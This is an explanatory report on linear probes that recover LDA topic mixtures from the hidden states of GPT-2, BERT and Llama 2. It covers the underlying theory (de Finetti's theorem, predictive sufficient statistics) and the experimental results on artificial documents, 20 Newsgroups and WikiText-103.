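# Linear probing of topic information across the layers of GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2

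## What are topic information, layers and linear probes?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If the classifier can predict some property of the input from those numbers alone, then they contain that property in a form that is easy to extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique to study what each layer of a network contributes. *LPASS* (2025), a study of software that finds security flaws in code, describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which a probe after each layer is trained to predict something simple and known in advance, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

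A document's topic is harder to define than its line count because one document can mix several topics. An article about a hurricane that struck during a war, for example, is about both. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to recover such mixtures from three families of language model, GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2. Their experiments are the main evidence on linear probing of topics in these models. The experiments later became part of a journal paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, which presents a broader theory of what a language model's internal vectors should contain.

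### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, BERT's 30,000 and Llama 2's 32,000. The embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. In BERT, this vector is the sum of three others, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two stretches of text it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The vectors at this stage don't depend on the neighbouring words, so "bank" has the same token vector in a sentence about a river as in one about the Federal Reserve.

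The token vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers (the transformer is the network design that all three models share). In each layer, an operation called attention first updates every token's vector with a weighted combination of information from other tokens' vectors, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The result is one new vector per token, of the same length as before, which the next layer takes as input. After just one transformer layer, the vector for "bank" can differ depending on whether "stream" or "federal" is nearby.

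A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer. For a 500-token document, the smallest GPT-2 produces 500 hidden states at the embedding layer and another 500 after each of its 12 transformer layers, each 768 numbers long. For probing, the last layer is the set of hidden states that feed the prediction head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

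The models differ in which tokens a hidden state can depend on. GPT-2 and Llama 2 are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from those before it, so the hidden state at position *i* can depend only on tokens 1 to *i*. BERT is bidirectional. It learns to predict tokens masked out of the input, and its attention runs in both directions, so any hidden state after the embedding layer can depend on the whole input.

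### The three models

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). BERT came from Google, and Meta described its Llama 2 model in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Llama 2's depth and width in the table below are from another probing study, *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023).

| Model | Parameters | Transformer layers | Vector width | Context length | Training objective | Year |
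|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 1,024 tokens | Predict the next token | 2019 |
| BERT (base) | 110 million | 12 | 768 | 512 tokens | Fill in masked tokens | 2018 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 4k tokens | Predict the next token | 2023 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million for the smallest GPT-2, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. They used the name "GPT-2" only for their largest model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, but probing papers usually use it for the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also probed GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers, width 1,024), GPT-2 large (774 million, 36 layers, width 1,280), BERT-large (24 layers, width 1,024) and Llama 2-Chat, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further for dialogue.

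The smallest GPT-2 and BERT-base have the same depth and width because Devlin and colleagues chose BERT's size to match OpenAI's first GPT model, and the smallest GPT-2 kept that model's dimensions. Comparing the two therefore holds size roughly constant, but little else. BERT's training masked 15% of tokens at random and added a second task, judging whether one passage followed another. Its training text was a collection of books plus English Wikipedia. OpenAI built GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and removed all Wikipedia pages. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens of public data, several hundred times as much text as BERT's 3.3 billion words.

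Context length, the number of tokens a model can process at once, matters for topics because a model may not be able to process a whole article at once. The topic experiments use WikiText-103, a collection of about 28,500 Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens in total, an average of about 3,500 tokens each. BERT can process about a seventh of an average article at once.

All three models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. Researchers still commonly study them because anyone can download their weights, run the models and record every hidden state, which is not possible with closed commercial models. The *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, where most people get open models, showed about 10 million downloads in one month in mid-2026.

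### Topics as distributions over words

Probing for topics requires a numerical definition of a topic. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a topic as a probability distribution over words. The most probable words show what the topic is about. A topic that gives high probability to "woods" and "stream" is about the countryside, and one that gives high probability to "federal" and "reserve" is about finance. "Bank" can have a high probability under both. The paper represents the gist of a document as a probability distribution over topics, which this report calls the document's topic mixture, θ. If θ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over war, weather and music, the document draws 70% of its words from the war topic.

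Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in the early 2000s, turns this into a full statistical model. It treats a collection of documents as the outcome of a random process:

1. For each of K topics, draw a distribution β over the vocabulary.
2. For each document, draw a topic mixture θ.
3. For each word position in the document, draw one topic according to θ.
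4. Draw the word itself from the β of that topic.

β and θ come from Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over sets of proportions. When a setting called α is small, most documents concentrate on one or two topics. A larger α spreads documents more evenly across topics, which makes their mixtures harder to recover.

The probability of a word in a document is the average of its probabilities under each topic, weighted by θ. Suppose "storm" has probability 0.001 under war, 0.03 under weather and 0.0005 under music. In the document with mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its probability is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.0068. Most of that comes from the weather topic, even though weather makes up only a fifth of the mixture. Because word probabilities depend on topics in this way, tracking topics can help a model predict words.

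LDA is not a realistic account of how people write, since it ignores grammar and word order. Shuffling a document's words doesn't change its probability under the model, a property called exchangeability. LDA is useful because it can be run in reverse, with a fitting procedure that takes only the documents and finds the topics and mixtures that would best account for their words. Zhang and colleagues fitted 20 topics to WikiText-103. Among them were topics they labelled by hand as War (with leading words "war", "forces", "battle" and "attack"), Weather ("storm", "hurricane", "winds" and "damage") and Music ("song", "album", "music" and "band"). Another topic, which they called Weaponry, had "ships", "fleet", "guns" and "aircraft", so an article on a naval battle would presumably divide its weight between War and Weaponry. With a different K, the boundary between them might fall somewhere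 else. The mixtures that serve as targets on real text are in this sense estimates, and Zhang and colleagues describe LDA as a proxy for the true topics. They have the true θ only for artificial documents, which they generated from an LDA model they specified themselves.

### Building the probe

With mixtures in hand, the procedure on real text runs as follows.

1. Fit LDA with K topics to a collection of documents, which yields a target mixture θ for each document. Zhang and colleagues used K = 20 and K = 100.
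2. Pass each document through the language model and record the hidden states. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change at any point.
3. Choose a layer. The default in *Deep de Finetti* is the last layer, with a further experiment on the others.
4. Pool the hidden states of that layer into a single vector *h* for the document.
5. Train the probe, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to output a mixture as close as possible to θ.

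Pooling is necessary because a document has hundreds or thousands of hidden states but only one topic mixture. The options are to average the hidden states, take the first, or take the last. In an autoregressive model, the first is a poor choice because it can reflect only the first token, while the last can draw on everything before it. In BERT, the first position holds a special marker that Devlin and colleagues added to summarise the input for classification, although they caution that its final vector is not a meaningful summary without further training on a task. Zhang and colleagues tried all three options and kept whichever recovered the topic mixture best. On real text, averaging worked best for every model. On artificial documents, the last hidden state worked best for the autoregressive model and averaging worked best for BERT. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated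 Tokens)* (2026) similarly found that, for text a model has itself generated, pooling across tokens gave a more informative vector than any single token did.

The probe's parameters are *W*, a table of weights with one row per topic and one column for each number in *h*, and *b*, which holds one constant per topic. Each topic's score is a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus its constant, and the softmax turns the K scores into a mixture. With 20 topics, the probe has 20 × 768 + 20 = 15,380 parameters for the smallest GPT-2 and 81,940 for Llama 2, whose vectors are wider. The larger probe can more easily fit chance patterns in its training documents, which is one reason to penalize large weights. Zhang and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and chose one a hundred times stronger for Llama 2 than for GPT-2 and BERT.

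Training minimises the cross-entropy between target and prediction. If *g*ₖ(*h*ᵢ) is the share that the probe gives to topic *k* in document *i*, and there are N documents, the loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ θᵢₖ log *g*ₖ(*h*ᵢ).

The loss is smallest when the predicted mixture equals the target, but even then it is zero only if the document has a single topic. For a target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives a loss of 0.887 in natural logarithms, and a perfect prediction still gives 0.802. This makes cross-entropy awkward to interpret, although it is good for training, so the results also use other measures.

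A probe can memorise its training documents, so it has to be scored on others. For 20 Newsgroups, a collection of informal posts to online discussion groups, Zhang and colleagues trained on 11,314 posts and scored on 7,532. For WikiText-103, they trained on 28,475 articles and scored on 60. With so few test articles, classifying one more correctly raises the accuracy of a single run by 1.7 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between models on Wikipedia text may mean little.

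### Scoring a predicted mixture

Top-topic accuracy is the share of documents for which the predicted and target mixtures have the same largest topic. Uniform random guessing would score 5% with 20 topics and 1% with 100. The L2 loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two mixtures across topics. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the amount of probability one would have to move between topics to turn the prediction into the target. Both losses are averaged over documents, and lower is better.

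In the earlier example, with target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the top topic is correct because the first entry is the largest in both. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Half the sum of the differences is 0.2, which means that a fifth of the probability is on the wrong topics.

A prediction can do badly on accuracy and well on the other two measures, or the reverse. If the target is (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) and the probe outputs (0.44, 0.45, 0.11), the prediction counts as an error on accuracy, although the total variation is only 0.01. If the probe outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the document with mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the prediction counts as correct on accuracy, although it gives weather and music almost no weight. Documents with closely balanced topics will lower accuracy even for a good probe, and the losses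 better show whether it has recovered the whole mixture.

The L2 figures in *Deep de Finetti* only make sense as sums of squares, without the square root that "L2" often implies. In one experiment with five topics, the average total variation is 0.141, so the L2 loss would be at least 0.126 with the root, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.041.

### Present and linearly readable

A linear probe computes weighted sums of the entries of *h*, so the logarithm of the ratio between any two topics' predicted shares is also a weighted sum of those entries, plus a constant. Topic information is linearly readable from a layer to the extent that some choice of weights makes these predictions accurate. A layer can also contain topic information that no linear probe can read.

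A pooled vector can fully determine a document's topic even when no linear probe can always predict it correctly. Suppose the vector consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1, and a document is about war when they are equal and about music when they differ. A linear probe computes a score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and predicts war if it is positive and music if it is negative. The scores for the two war cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive for both predictions to be correct. The scores for the two music cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2*c*, which would require *c* to be negative, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly.

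In trained models, a linear probe can miss part of the information that is present. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, the preprint that preceded the journal paper of the same title, trained small transformers on sequences of random numbers and probed them for summaries of the distribution behind each sequence. A linear probe recovered the simpler summaries well but was less exact on some of the more volatile ones. Adding one layer with a nonlinear step to the probe improved the match. The transformer was the same in both cases, so the linear probe caused at least part of the error.

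The distinction matters most for questions about depth. Every later layer is a fixed function of the embedding layer's output, so the hidden states after GPT-2's twelfth transformer layer cannot contain anything about the document that the complete sequence of embeddings lacked. Later layers can only rearrange the topic information or lose some of it. Pooling discards a good deal of information by averaging the hidden states, and a later layer may have put topic information into a form that survives this averaging. Even so, a rise in a probe's score from one layer to the next means that the topic information has become easier to read, not that the layer has added any.

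Linear separability does not have to increase with depth. It did increase steadily in the networks studied in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which attributes this to training, because the classes have to be linearly separable at the final layer for the linear classifier that follows. Training a language model places a similar requirement on its final layer for the next or masked word, but it does not require topics to be linearly readable at any layer.

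A more powerful probe would come closer to measuring whether topic information is present, but a powerful enough one could work out the topics itself from little more than a list of which words occur. A high score would then be little evidence about the language model. Zhang and colleagues kept their probe linear for this reason, so that the statistical learning would lie in the language model. However, a low score from a linear probe could mean either that the information is missing or that it is stored in some other form.

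## Why would predicting words make a model encode topics?

A language model's training text has no topic labels, and training only rewards the model for giving high probability to the right word. Zhang and colleagues still expected such a model to track topics, because of a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. The theorem concerns exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same when their elements are reordered. For these sequences, the best possible next-word predictor behaves as if it were estimating a hidden property of the whole sequence. In a document generated by LDA, that property is the topic mixture.

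### De Finetti's theorem

The words of an exchangeable sequence can depend on each other. In a document generated by LDA, "storm" near the beginning makes "hurricane" more likely later, because it suggests that the document is partly about weather.

De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence can be described as a process with two stages. The first stage draws a hidden quantity θ once, from some distribution p(θ). The second stage draws every element independently from a distribution that θ determines. For the first *n* words, this gives

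p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁|θ) × … × p(xₙ|θ) p(θ) dθ.

The integral averages over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probability. The words are independent once θ is known, so they depend on each other only because θ is unknown. The theorem derives θ from the symmetry alone, without assuming anything about hidden causes.

The topics come from LDA, not from the theorem. For words from a finite vocabulary, the theorem's θ is in general a full list of word probabilities, which would have 50,257 entries for GPT-2's vocabulary. LDA assumes that every such list is a blend of the same K topics, so K proportions are enough to specify it. θ can therefore stand for both de Finetti's hidden quantity and a topic mixture.

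The theorem also requires an infinite sequence, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), a paper on steering language models, states when applying it. For example, drawing two balls without replacement from a bag with one red and one black ball gives red-black or black-red, each with probability 1/2, so the sequence is exchangeable. If a hidden θ gave the probability of red on each draw, the probability of two reds would be the average of θ². Two reds never occur, so θ would always have to be 0, but then red could never come first. LDA avoids this problem because it could keep adding words to a document forever.

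### From the theorem to the next word

Write x₁:ₙ for the first *n* words. The probability of the next word follows in four steps.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, p(xₙ₊₁|x₁:ₙ) = p(x₁:ₙ₊₁) / p(x₁:ₙ).
2. Applying de Finetti's theorem to the numerator, and writing the last word's factor separately, gives ∫ p(xₙ₊₁|θ) p(x₁:ₙ|θ) p(θ) dθ / p(x₁:ₙ).
3. The denominator does not depend on θ, so it can move inside the integral: ∫ p(xₙ₊₁|θ) [p(x₁:ₙ|θ) p(θ) / p(x₁:ₙ)] dθ.
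4. By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets is p(θ|x₁:ₙ), the probability of θ given the words so far. Therefore

p(xₙ₊₁|x₁:ₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁|θ) p(θ|x₁:ₙ) dθ.

The distribution p(θ|x₁:ₙ), called the posterior, describes how plausible each topic mixture θ is given the words so far. The equation means that an ideal predictor acts as if it first computed the posterior and then averaged the predictions of all the mixtures, weighted by their plausibility.

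Suppose only two mixtures are possible and they are equally likely. The word "storm" has probability 0.02 under the first, which is mostly weather, and 0.002 under the second, which is mostly war. Before any words appear, the probability of "storm" is the average, 0.011. If the first word is "storm", the posterior probability of the weather mixture rises from 0.5 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.002), or about 0.91. The probability that the second word is also "storm" is then 0.91 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.002, or about 0.018, and a predictor that gives any other number will do worse on average.

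The words "as if" are needed because the equation describes only the model's outputs. A table listing the correct probabilities for every possible beginning of a document would satisfy it without inferring anything. The reason to look inside the model is that GPT-2's prediction head computes its output from a single hidden state, so anything about the earlier words that affects the prediction must be in that hidden state.

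### How much of the posterior a prediction needs

Under LDA, a word's probability is a weighted sum of the topic shares, so averaging over the posterior gives

p(word|x₁:ₙ) = Σₖ βₖ(word) E[θₖ|x₁:ₙ],

where E[θₖ|x₁:ₙ] is the average share of topic *k* under the posterior. Only these K averages, the posterior mean, affect the prediction.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling*, proved that the step also works in reverse. If a model predicts a missing word as well as possible, and no topic's word distribution is a combination of the others, the posterior mean can be computed as weighted sums of the model's output probabilities. The equation above gives one linear equation for each word in the vocabulary, with only K unknowns.

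A perfect prediction of one word reveals only the mean of the posterior over topic shares. Suppose one document is certainly half war and half weather, while another is equally likely to be all war or all weather. Both have the same posterior mean, so the probabilities for the next word are also the same. Only the joint probabilities of two or more words differ, because in the second document a word about weather makes another one more likely. Luo and colleagues' theorem shows that predicting two missing words jointly also determines the variances of the topic shares, and that predicting more words determines finer details of the posterior. Next-word prediction therefore guarantees roughly what Zhang and colleagues' probe outputs, which is a single topic mixture.

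Real models don't predict perfectly, so Luo and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect ones. If a model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by ε, the mean squared error in recovering one topic's posterior share is at most 2κ²ε, where κ is larger when topics are harder to tell apart by their words. With κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.18, which allows a typical error of about 0.42 in a share that ranges from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very good or the topics are very distinct. Luo and colleagues found κ to be small in their experiments.

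The theorem does not depend on how topic mixtures are distributed across documents. LDA assumes a Dirichlet distribution, while other topic models allow for topics that tend to occur together. The training objective is the same in each case, so a model can learn whichever pattern its documents have. In experiments on artificial documents, models trained this way performed about as well as inference with the correct topic model and better than inference with a wrong one.

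These results concern output probabilities, whereas a probe reads the hidden state. The difference matters because the head's softmax exponentiates weighted sums of the hidden state's entries. A linear probe with its own softmax can still recover the posterior mean exactly if each topic has at least one word that occurs under no other topic. For example, if "hurricane" occurs only under weather, the logarithm of weather's share is the log-probability of "hurricane" minus a constant. That log-probability is the head's score for "hurricane" minus a term common to all words. A probe could copy the head's weights for one such word per topic and adjust the constants. The common term would cancel in the probe's softmax, so the probe would output the correct mixture. When topics share all their words, as many do, ideal prediction still determines the posterior mean, but a linear probe may recover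 it only approximately.

Training tasks other than next-word prediction can also lead a model to encode topics. *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020) analysed a model trained to judge whether two pieces of text come from the same document. Under the assumptions of a topic model, this task also produces vectors from which linear predictors can read the topic posterior. A similar derivation exists for BERT's masked-word prediction. So finding topics in GPT-2 with a probe is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that next-word prediction in particular caused the model to encode them.

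### Predictive sufficient statistics

The theory that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2024 and 2025 replaces exchangeability with a more general idea. A statistic is any summary computed from data. A predictive sufficient statistic is a summary T(x₁:ₙ) that loses nothing relevant to the next element:

p(xₙ₊₁|x₁:ₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁|T(x₁:ₙ)).

Zhang and colleagues argue that the hidden states of autoregressive models correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data so far that keep everything useful for predicting what comes next. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are such a summary, because their order adds nothing. What a hidden state should contain depends on how the data were generated. If the data are exchangeable, it should contain what they reveal about the latent parameter θ. If the data come from a system that moves between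 unobserved states, it should contain the probability that the system is in each state. If the data come from one of a fixed set of hypotheses, it should contain the probability of each hypothesis.

The 2024 preprint tested the second case with a small three-layer transformer. The training sequences were 500 tokens long, used a vocabulary of 64 symbols, and came from a system with four hidden states. After *n* symbols, the ideal predictor needs the probabilities of the system's next state. A linear probe on the transformer's vector for symbol *n* identified the most probable next state 90.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A probe for the same probabilities on the vector for symbol *n* + 1 was 66.6% accurate, although this figure varied a lot between training runs. By then the transformer had processed one more symbol, and the old probabilities were no longer needed for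 the next prediction. The drop in accuracy is better evidence for the theory than a high score alone, because it suggests that what a linear probe can read changes with what the next prediction requires.

The preprint tested the third case with points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. The probe identified the most probable rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With rectangles of uneven widths, the figures were 66% and 88.5%. The models were tiny and their data simple, but the experiments had a correct answer to compare with, which natural text lacks.

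The last hidden state of an ideal predictor is a predictive sufficient statistic almost by definition. The head computes the right probabilities from that state, so it can't be missing any relevant information. The claim becomes informative only when the data have a known structure that determines what the summary should be. For example, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that if each token depends only on the one before it, the current token is already a sufficient summary. A perfect predictor of such data would not need to track anything like a topic.

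Sufficiency also doesn't determine how a model stores the information. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* proves that any invertible linear transformation of a sufficient vector is also sufficient, so two equally good models can store the same mixture along different directions. A linear probe can undo such a transformation, which is why its weights have to be fitted separately for each model. An invertible nonlinear transformation also preserves sufficiency, but a linear probe might not be able to undo it.

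Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, adds two qualifications. The first is that a posterior mean is not always sufficient for prediction. Suppose the data are numbers from a bell curve with an unknown centre. Two posteriors for the centre may have the same mean, but if one is wider, its prediction for the next number should be more spread out. In LDA, the posterior mean is sufficient for predicting a single next word because the word's probability is a weighted sum of the topic shares.

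The second qualification is that a model can predict poorly even when its hidden state is rich in topic information. Chedid splits the loss in excess of the ideal into a part due to information missing from the hidden state and a part due to the head's poor use of the information that is there. Neither part can be negative, so the hidden state of a model that predicts almost perfectly must be missing almost no relevant information.

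### Real text is not exchangeable

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but are not equally probable as newspaper sentences, and most other orderings of those words are not English. Zhang and colleagues accept that text isn't exchangeable at the level of syntax, but call exchangeability "a reasonable starting assumption for topic structure" because topics depend little on word order. A reader could still tell that an article was about a hurricane if its words were shuffled.

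This reply justifies using LDA to estimate a document's topics. It does less to justify the step from prediction to topics, because that step needs the words themselves to be exchangeable. Without that assumption, the corresponding equation is

p(xₙ₊₁|x₁:ₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁|θ, x₁:ₙ) p(θ|x₁:ₙ) dθ.

Without exchangeability, the earlier words appear in both factors, so θ no longer summarises everything that matters about them. The equation also holds for any other hidden quantity, such as the author's birthday, so it gives no reason to expect a model to track topics in particular.

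A weaker argument for topics still holds. A model that predicts real text well has to use whatever information helps, and the topic sometimes does. After "the United", the next word is probably "States" in almost any article. After "the main cause of the damage was the", an article about a hurricane and one about a battle are likely to continue differently. A good predictor should distinguish between the two articles after the second phrase but has little need to after the first. This gives reason to expect some topic information in the hidden states, in an amount that varies from word to word. It doesn't imply that any one hidden state contains the document's full topic mixture, which may be one reason why averaging over positions worked best on real text.

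Word order can matter for topics too. A biographical article might cover its subject's childhood, then a war, then a career in music. A reader halfway through the war section should expect more words about war, whatever the proportions in the whole article. LDA assigns the article a single topic mixture regardless of where each topic occurs, while a good next-word predictor would give more weight to recent paragraphs. LDA's mixture would then differ from the model's estimate of the current topic even if the model tracked topics perfectly.

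Other researchers have relaxed the exchangeability assumption. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* also considers Markov-exchangeable sequences, whose probability depends on how often each token follows each other token. The hidden quantity is a table of transition probabilities, which allows for some local word order. For GPT-2's vocabulary, however, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, and it still wouldn't represent grammar that spans more than two words. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, considers sequences that each come from one of several processes, chosen at the start. Each process has its own internal order, so these sequences are closer to a document with one subject and normal grammar. The post's initial results are consistent with transformers representing how probable each process is. A model can therefore probably track a lasting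 property of a sequence even if the sequence isn't exchangeable, although these experiments used artificial data.

### Which hidden states the theory covers

The theory constrains the hidden state used for the prediction, which in GPT-2 and Llama 2 is the last layer's hidden state at the current position, but not how the earlier layers produce it. One 12-layer model could compute the topic mixture in its second layer and carry it forward, while another could spread the relevant information over many positions and combine it only in the twelfth. Both models could predict equally well, but a probe on the sixth layer could give very different results.

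Predicting which layers encode topics requires further assumptions about how transformers compute. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers trained on sequences from systems with hidden states. They found that the first attention layer performed a partial form of Bayesian updating, limited by what attention can compute in parallel, and that later layers refined the result. If GPT-2 handled topics similarly, a probe might already perform well on the first layer's output. The explanation would lie in transformers and their training, since de Finetti's theorem applies equally to a predictor with no layers.

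### The test on artificial documents

Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on documents that satisfy its assumptions exactly. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from an LDA model with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They then trained a small autoregressive transformer and a small BERT from scratch on these documents and probed both for the true topic mixtures. They compared the probes with LDA's estimates and with a trained word embedder, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the other words in the document.

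The experiment used α values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, where α controls how evenly documents mix their topics. The table shows top-topic accuracy for α = 0.5 and α = 1. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | 82.8% | 70.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 46.6% |
| Word embedder | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Even LDA, which assumes the same process that produced the documents, is wrong about a fifth of the time at α = 1, because the documents are short and their topics are often closely balanced. If α = 1 applies to each topic, every possible mixture is equally likely, and the largest topic's share averages 46%, against 26% for the second largest. In many documents the gap is much smaller, and 100 words are too few to show which topic is larger. The results are therefore best compared with LDA's score rather than with 100%.

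At α = 0.5, both transformers come within about four points of LDA, roughly as the theory predicts for good but imperfect predictors. At α = 1, the autoregressive transformer is nine points behind and BERT is 33 behind. Topic mixtures are more even at α = 1, which makes documents more alike. Knowing a document's topics then improves word predictions less, so training puts less pressure on a model to learn them. BERT also had only a million words of training text, and may not have learned to predict well enough for the theory to apply to it. Its low score does not refute the theory, which is about ideal predictors.

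### The word embedder and the five-by-five control

The word embedder's results are a more serious problem. It beats both transformers at both settings and nearly matches LDA at α = 1, although it cannot combine information from different words. If a probe can recover topics from vectors that ignore context, then a high score is weak evidence that a transformer has inferred anything about the document.

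The word embedder succeeds because the artificial documents are exchangeable, meaning that word order carries no information. The word counts therefore contain everything a document can reveal about θ. The average of a document's word vectors is a weighted sum of those counts, so if the vectors are distinct enough, a linear probe on the average can give each word its own weight for each topic. For documents with a single topic, this would be the correct Bayesian calculation, because the evidence for one topic over another is a sum with one term per word. For mixed documents it is an approximation, but evidently a good one. Exchangeability thus makes the theory apply exactly to the artificial documents, but it also makes their topics easy to recover without the inference that the theory describes.

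The transformer's best results came from the last hidden state alone, so it had to combine the evidence from all 100 words in one position through attention. A word embedder's vector for the last word reflects only that word, so combining the evidence requires averaging the vectors outside the model. This difference favours the transformer, but it doesn't show that training produced this ability, because attention with random weights also blends the vectors of earlier words.

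Zhang and colleagues answered the objection with another experiment. They generated five datasets with different topics, trained one model on each, and probed every model on every dataset, for 25 combinations. If the models only passed on which words had occurred and the probe inferred the topics from them, it shouldn't matter which dataset a model had trained on. But the topics were easier to recover when a model was probed on the dataset it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned the topic structure of its training data.

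The control rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the probe learns the topics entirely by itself. It is less able to distinguish a transformer that infers a document's mixture from one that has only learned good word vectors. Training on a dataset can give words from the same topic similar vectors, which would help a probe more on that dataset than on others. A word embedder trained on each of the five datasets might therefore show the same pattern. Running the same 25 combinations with word embedders would test this, because any advantage beyond the embedders' would have to come from how the transformers combine words.

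## How much topic information can be read from the last layer?

With 20 topics to choose from, a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer picks the same main topic as LDA for 87% of Wikipedia articles. The same probe on a GPT-2 with random weights does so for 58%. On newsgroup posts, the figures are 61% and 27%. These results come from the second half of *Deep de Finetti*, where Zhang and colleagues moved from artificial documents to real text, which is not exchangeable.

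### The experiment on real text

The two collections differ in style as well as length. 20 Newsgroups contains about 18,000 posts that read like informal emails, while WikiText-103 consists of articles that Wikipedia classifies as Good or Featured. Zhang and colleagues probed seven pretrained models, plus a GPT-2 with random weights, which they call Null GPT-2, to separate what the language model contributes from what the probe can learn by itself.

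They fitted LDA to each collection with three random seeds. LDA starts from random values, so each fit produces somewhat different topics. One fit might separate War and Weaponry, for example, while another merges them. The probe's targets therefore differ between fits, and using several makes the results depend less on one arbitrary division of the collection into topics.

On 20 Newsgroups with K = 20, the probe's target is still a post's LDA topic mixture, not the discussion group it came from. The LDA topics need not match the twenty groups.

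The table gives top-topic accuracy, then total variation, the share of probability on the wrong topics. The scores come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the 2025 journal paper by Zhang and colleagues repeats the conclusion that language models encode LDA's topic mixtures in natural text, but gives no scores.

| Model | 20 Newsgroups, K = 20 | 20 Newsgroups, K = 100 | WikiText-103, K = 20 | WikiText-103, K = 100 |
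|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 61.4% / 0.211 | 42.3% / 0.192 | 86.7% / 0.098 | 73.9% / 0.089 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 62.6% / 0.209 | 42.9% / 0.190 | 88.2% / 0.097 | 74.2% / 0.097 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 62.4% / 0.208 | 43.1% / 0.189 | 88.5% / 0.094 | 74.2% / 0.088 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6% / 0.206 | 43.3% / 0.189 | 87.3% / 0.091 | 70.4% / 0.090 |
| Llama 2-Chat (7B) | 62.9% / 0.207 | 43.2% / 0.189 | 85.3% / 0.094 | 69.9% / 0.090 |
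| BERT (110M) | 56.3% / 0.222 | 38.6% / 0.191 | 84.9% / 0.103 | 72.4% / 0.097 |
| BERT-large (336M) | 55.2% / 0.226 | 38.9% / 0.191 | 85.4% / 0.111 | 72.1% / 0.104 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (124M) | 27.3% / 0.322 | 13.8% / 0.248 | 58.1% / 0.247 | 32.9% / 0.195 |

Every trained model scores far above the untrained one in all four settings. The untrained model is a stricter comparison than uniform random guessing. If some topics dominate more documents than others, a probe can beat random guessing by always predicting the most common one.

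Total variation measures how much probability the probe puts on the wrong topics across the whole mixture. With 20 topics, GPT-2's probe misplaces about a fifth of the probability for an average newsgroup post and about a tenth for an average Wikipedia article. These errors are 34% lower for the posts and 60% lower for the articles than with the untrained model.

### Why the scores differ between collections

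Wikipedia articles are probably easier because they are long. LDA can estimate an article's topics from many hundreds of words, and the language model also processes more text. In a post of a few dozen words, one or two unusual words can change LDA's estimate considerably. The probes for WikiText-103 also had about 2.5 times as many training documents.

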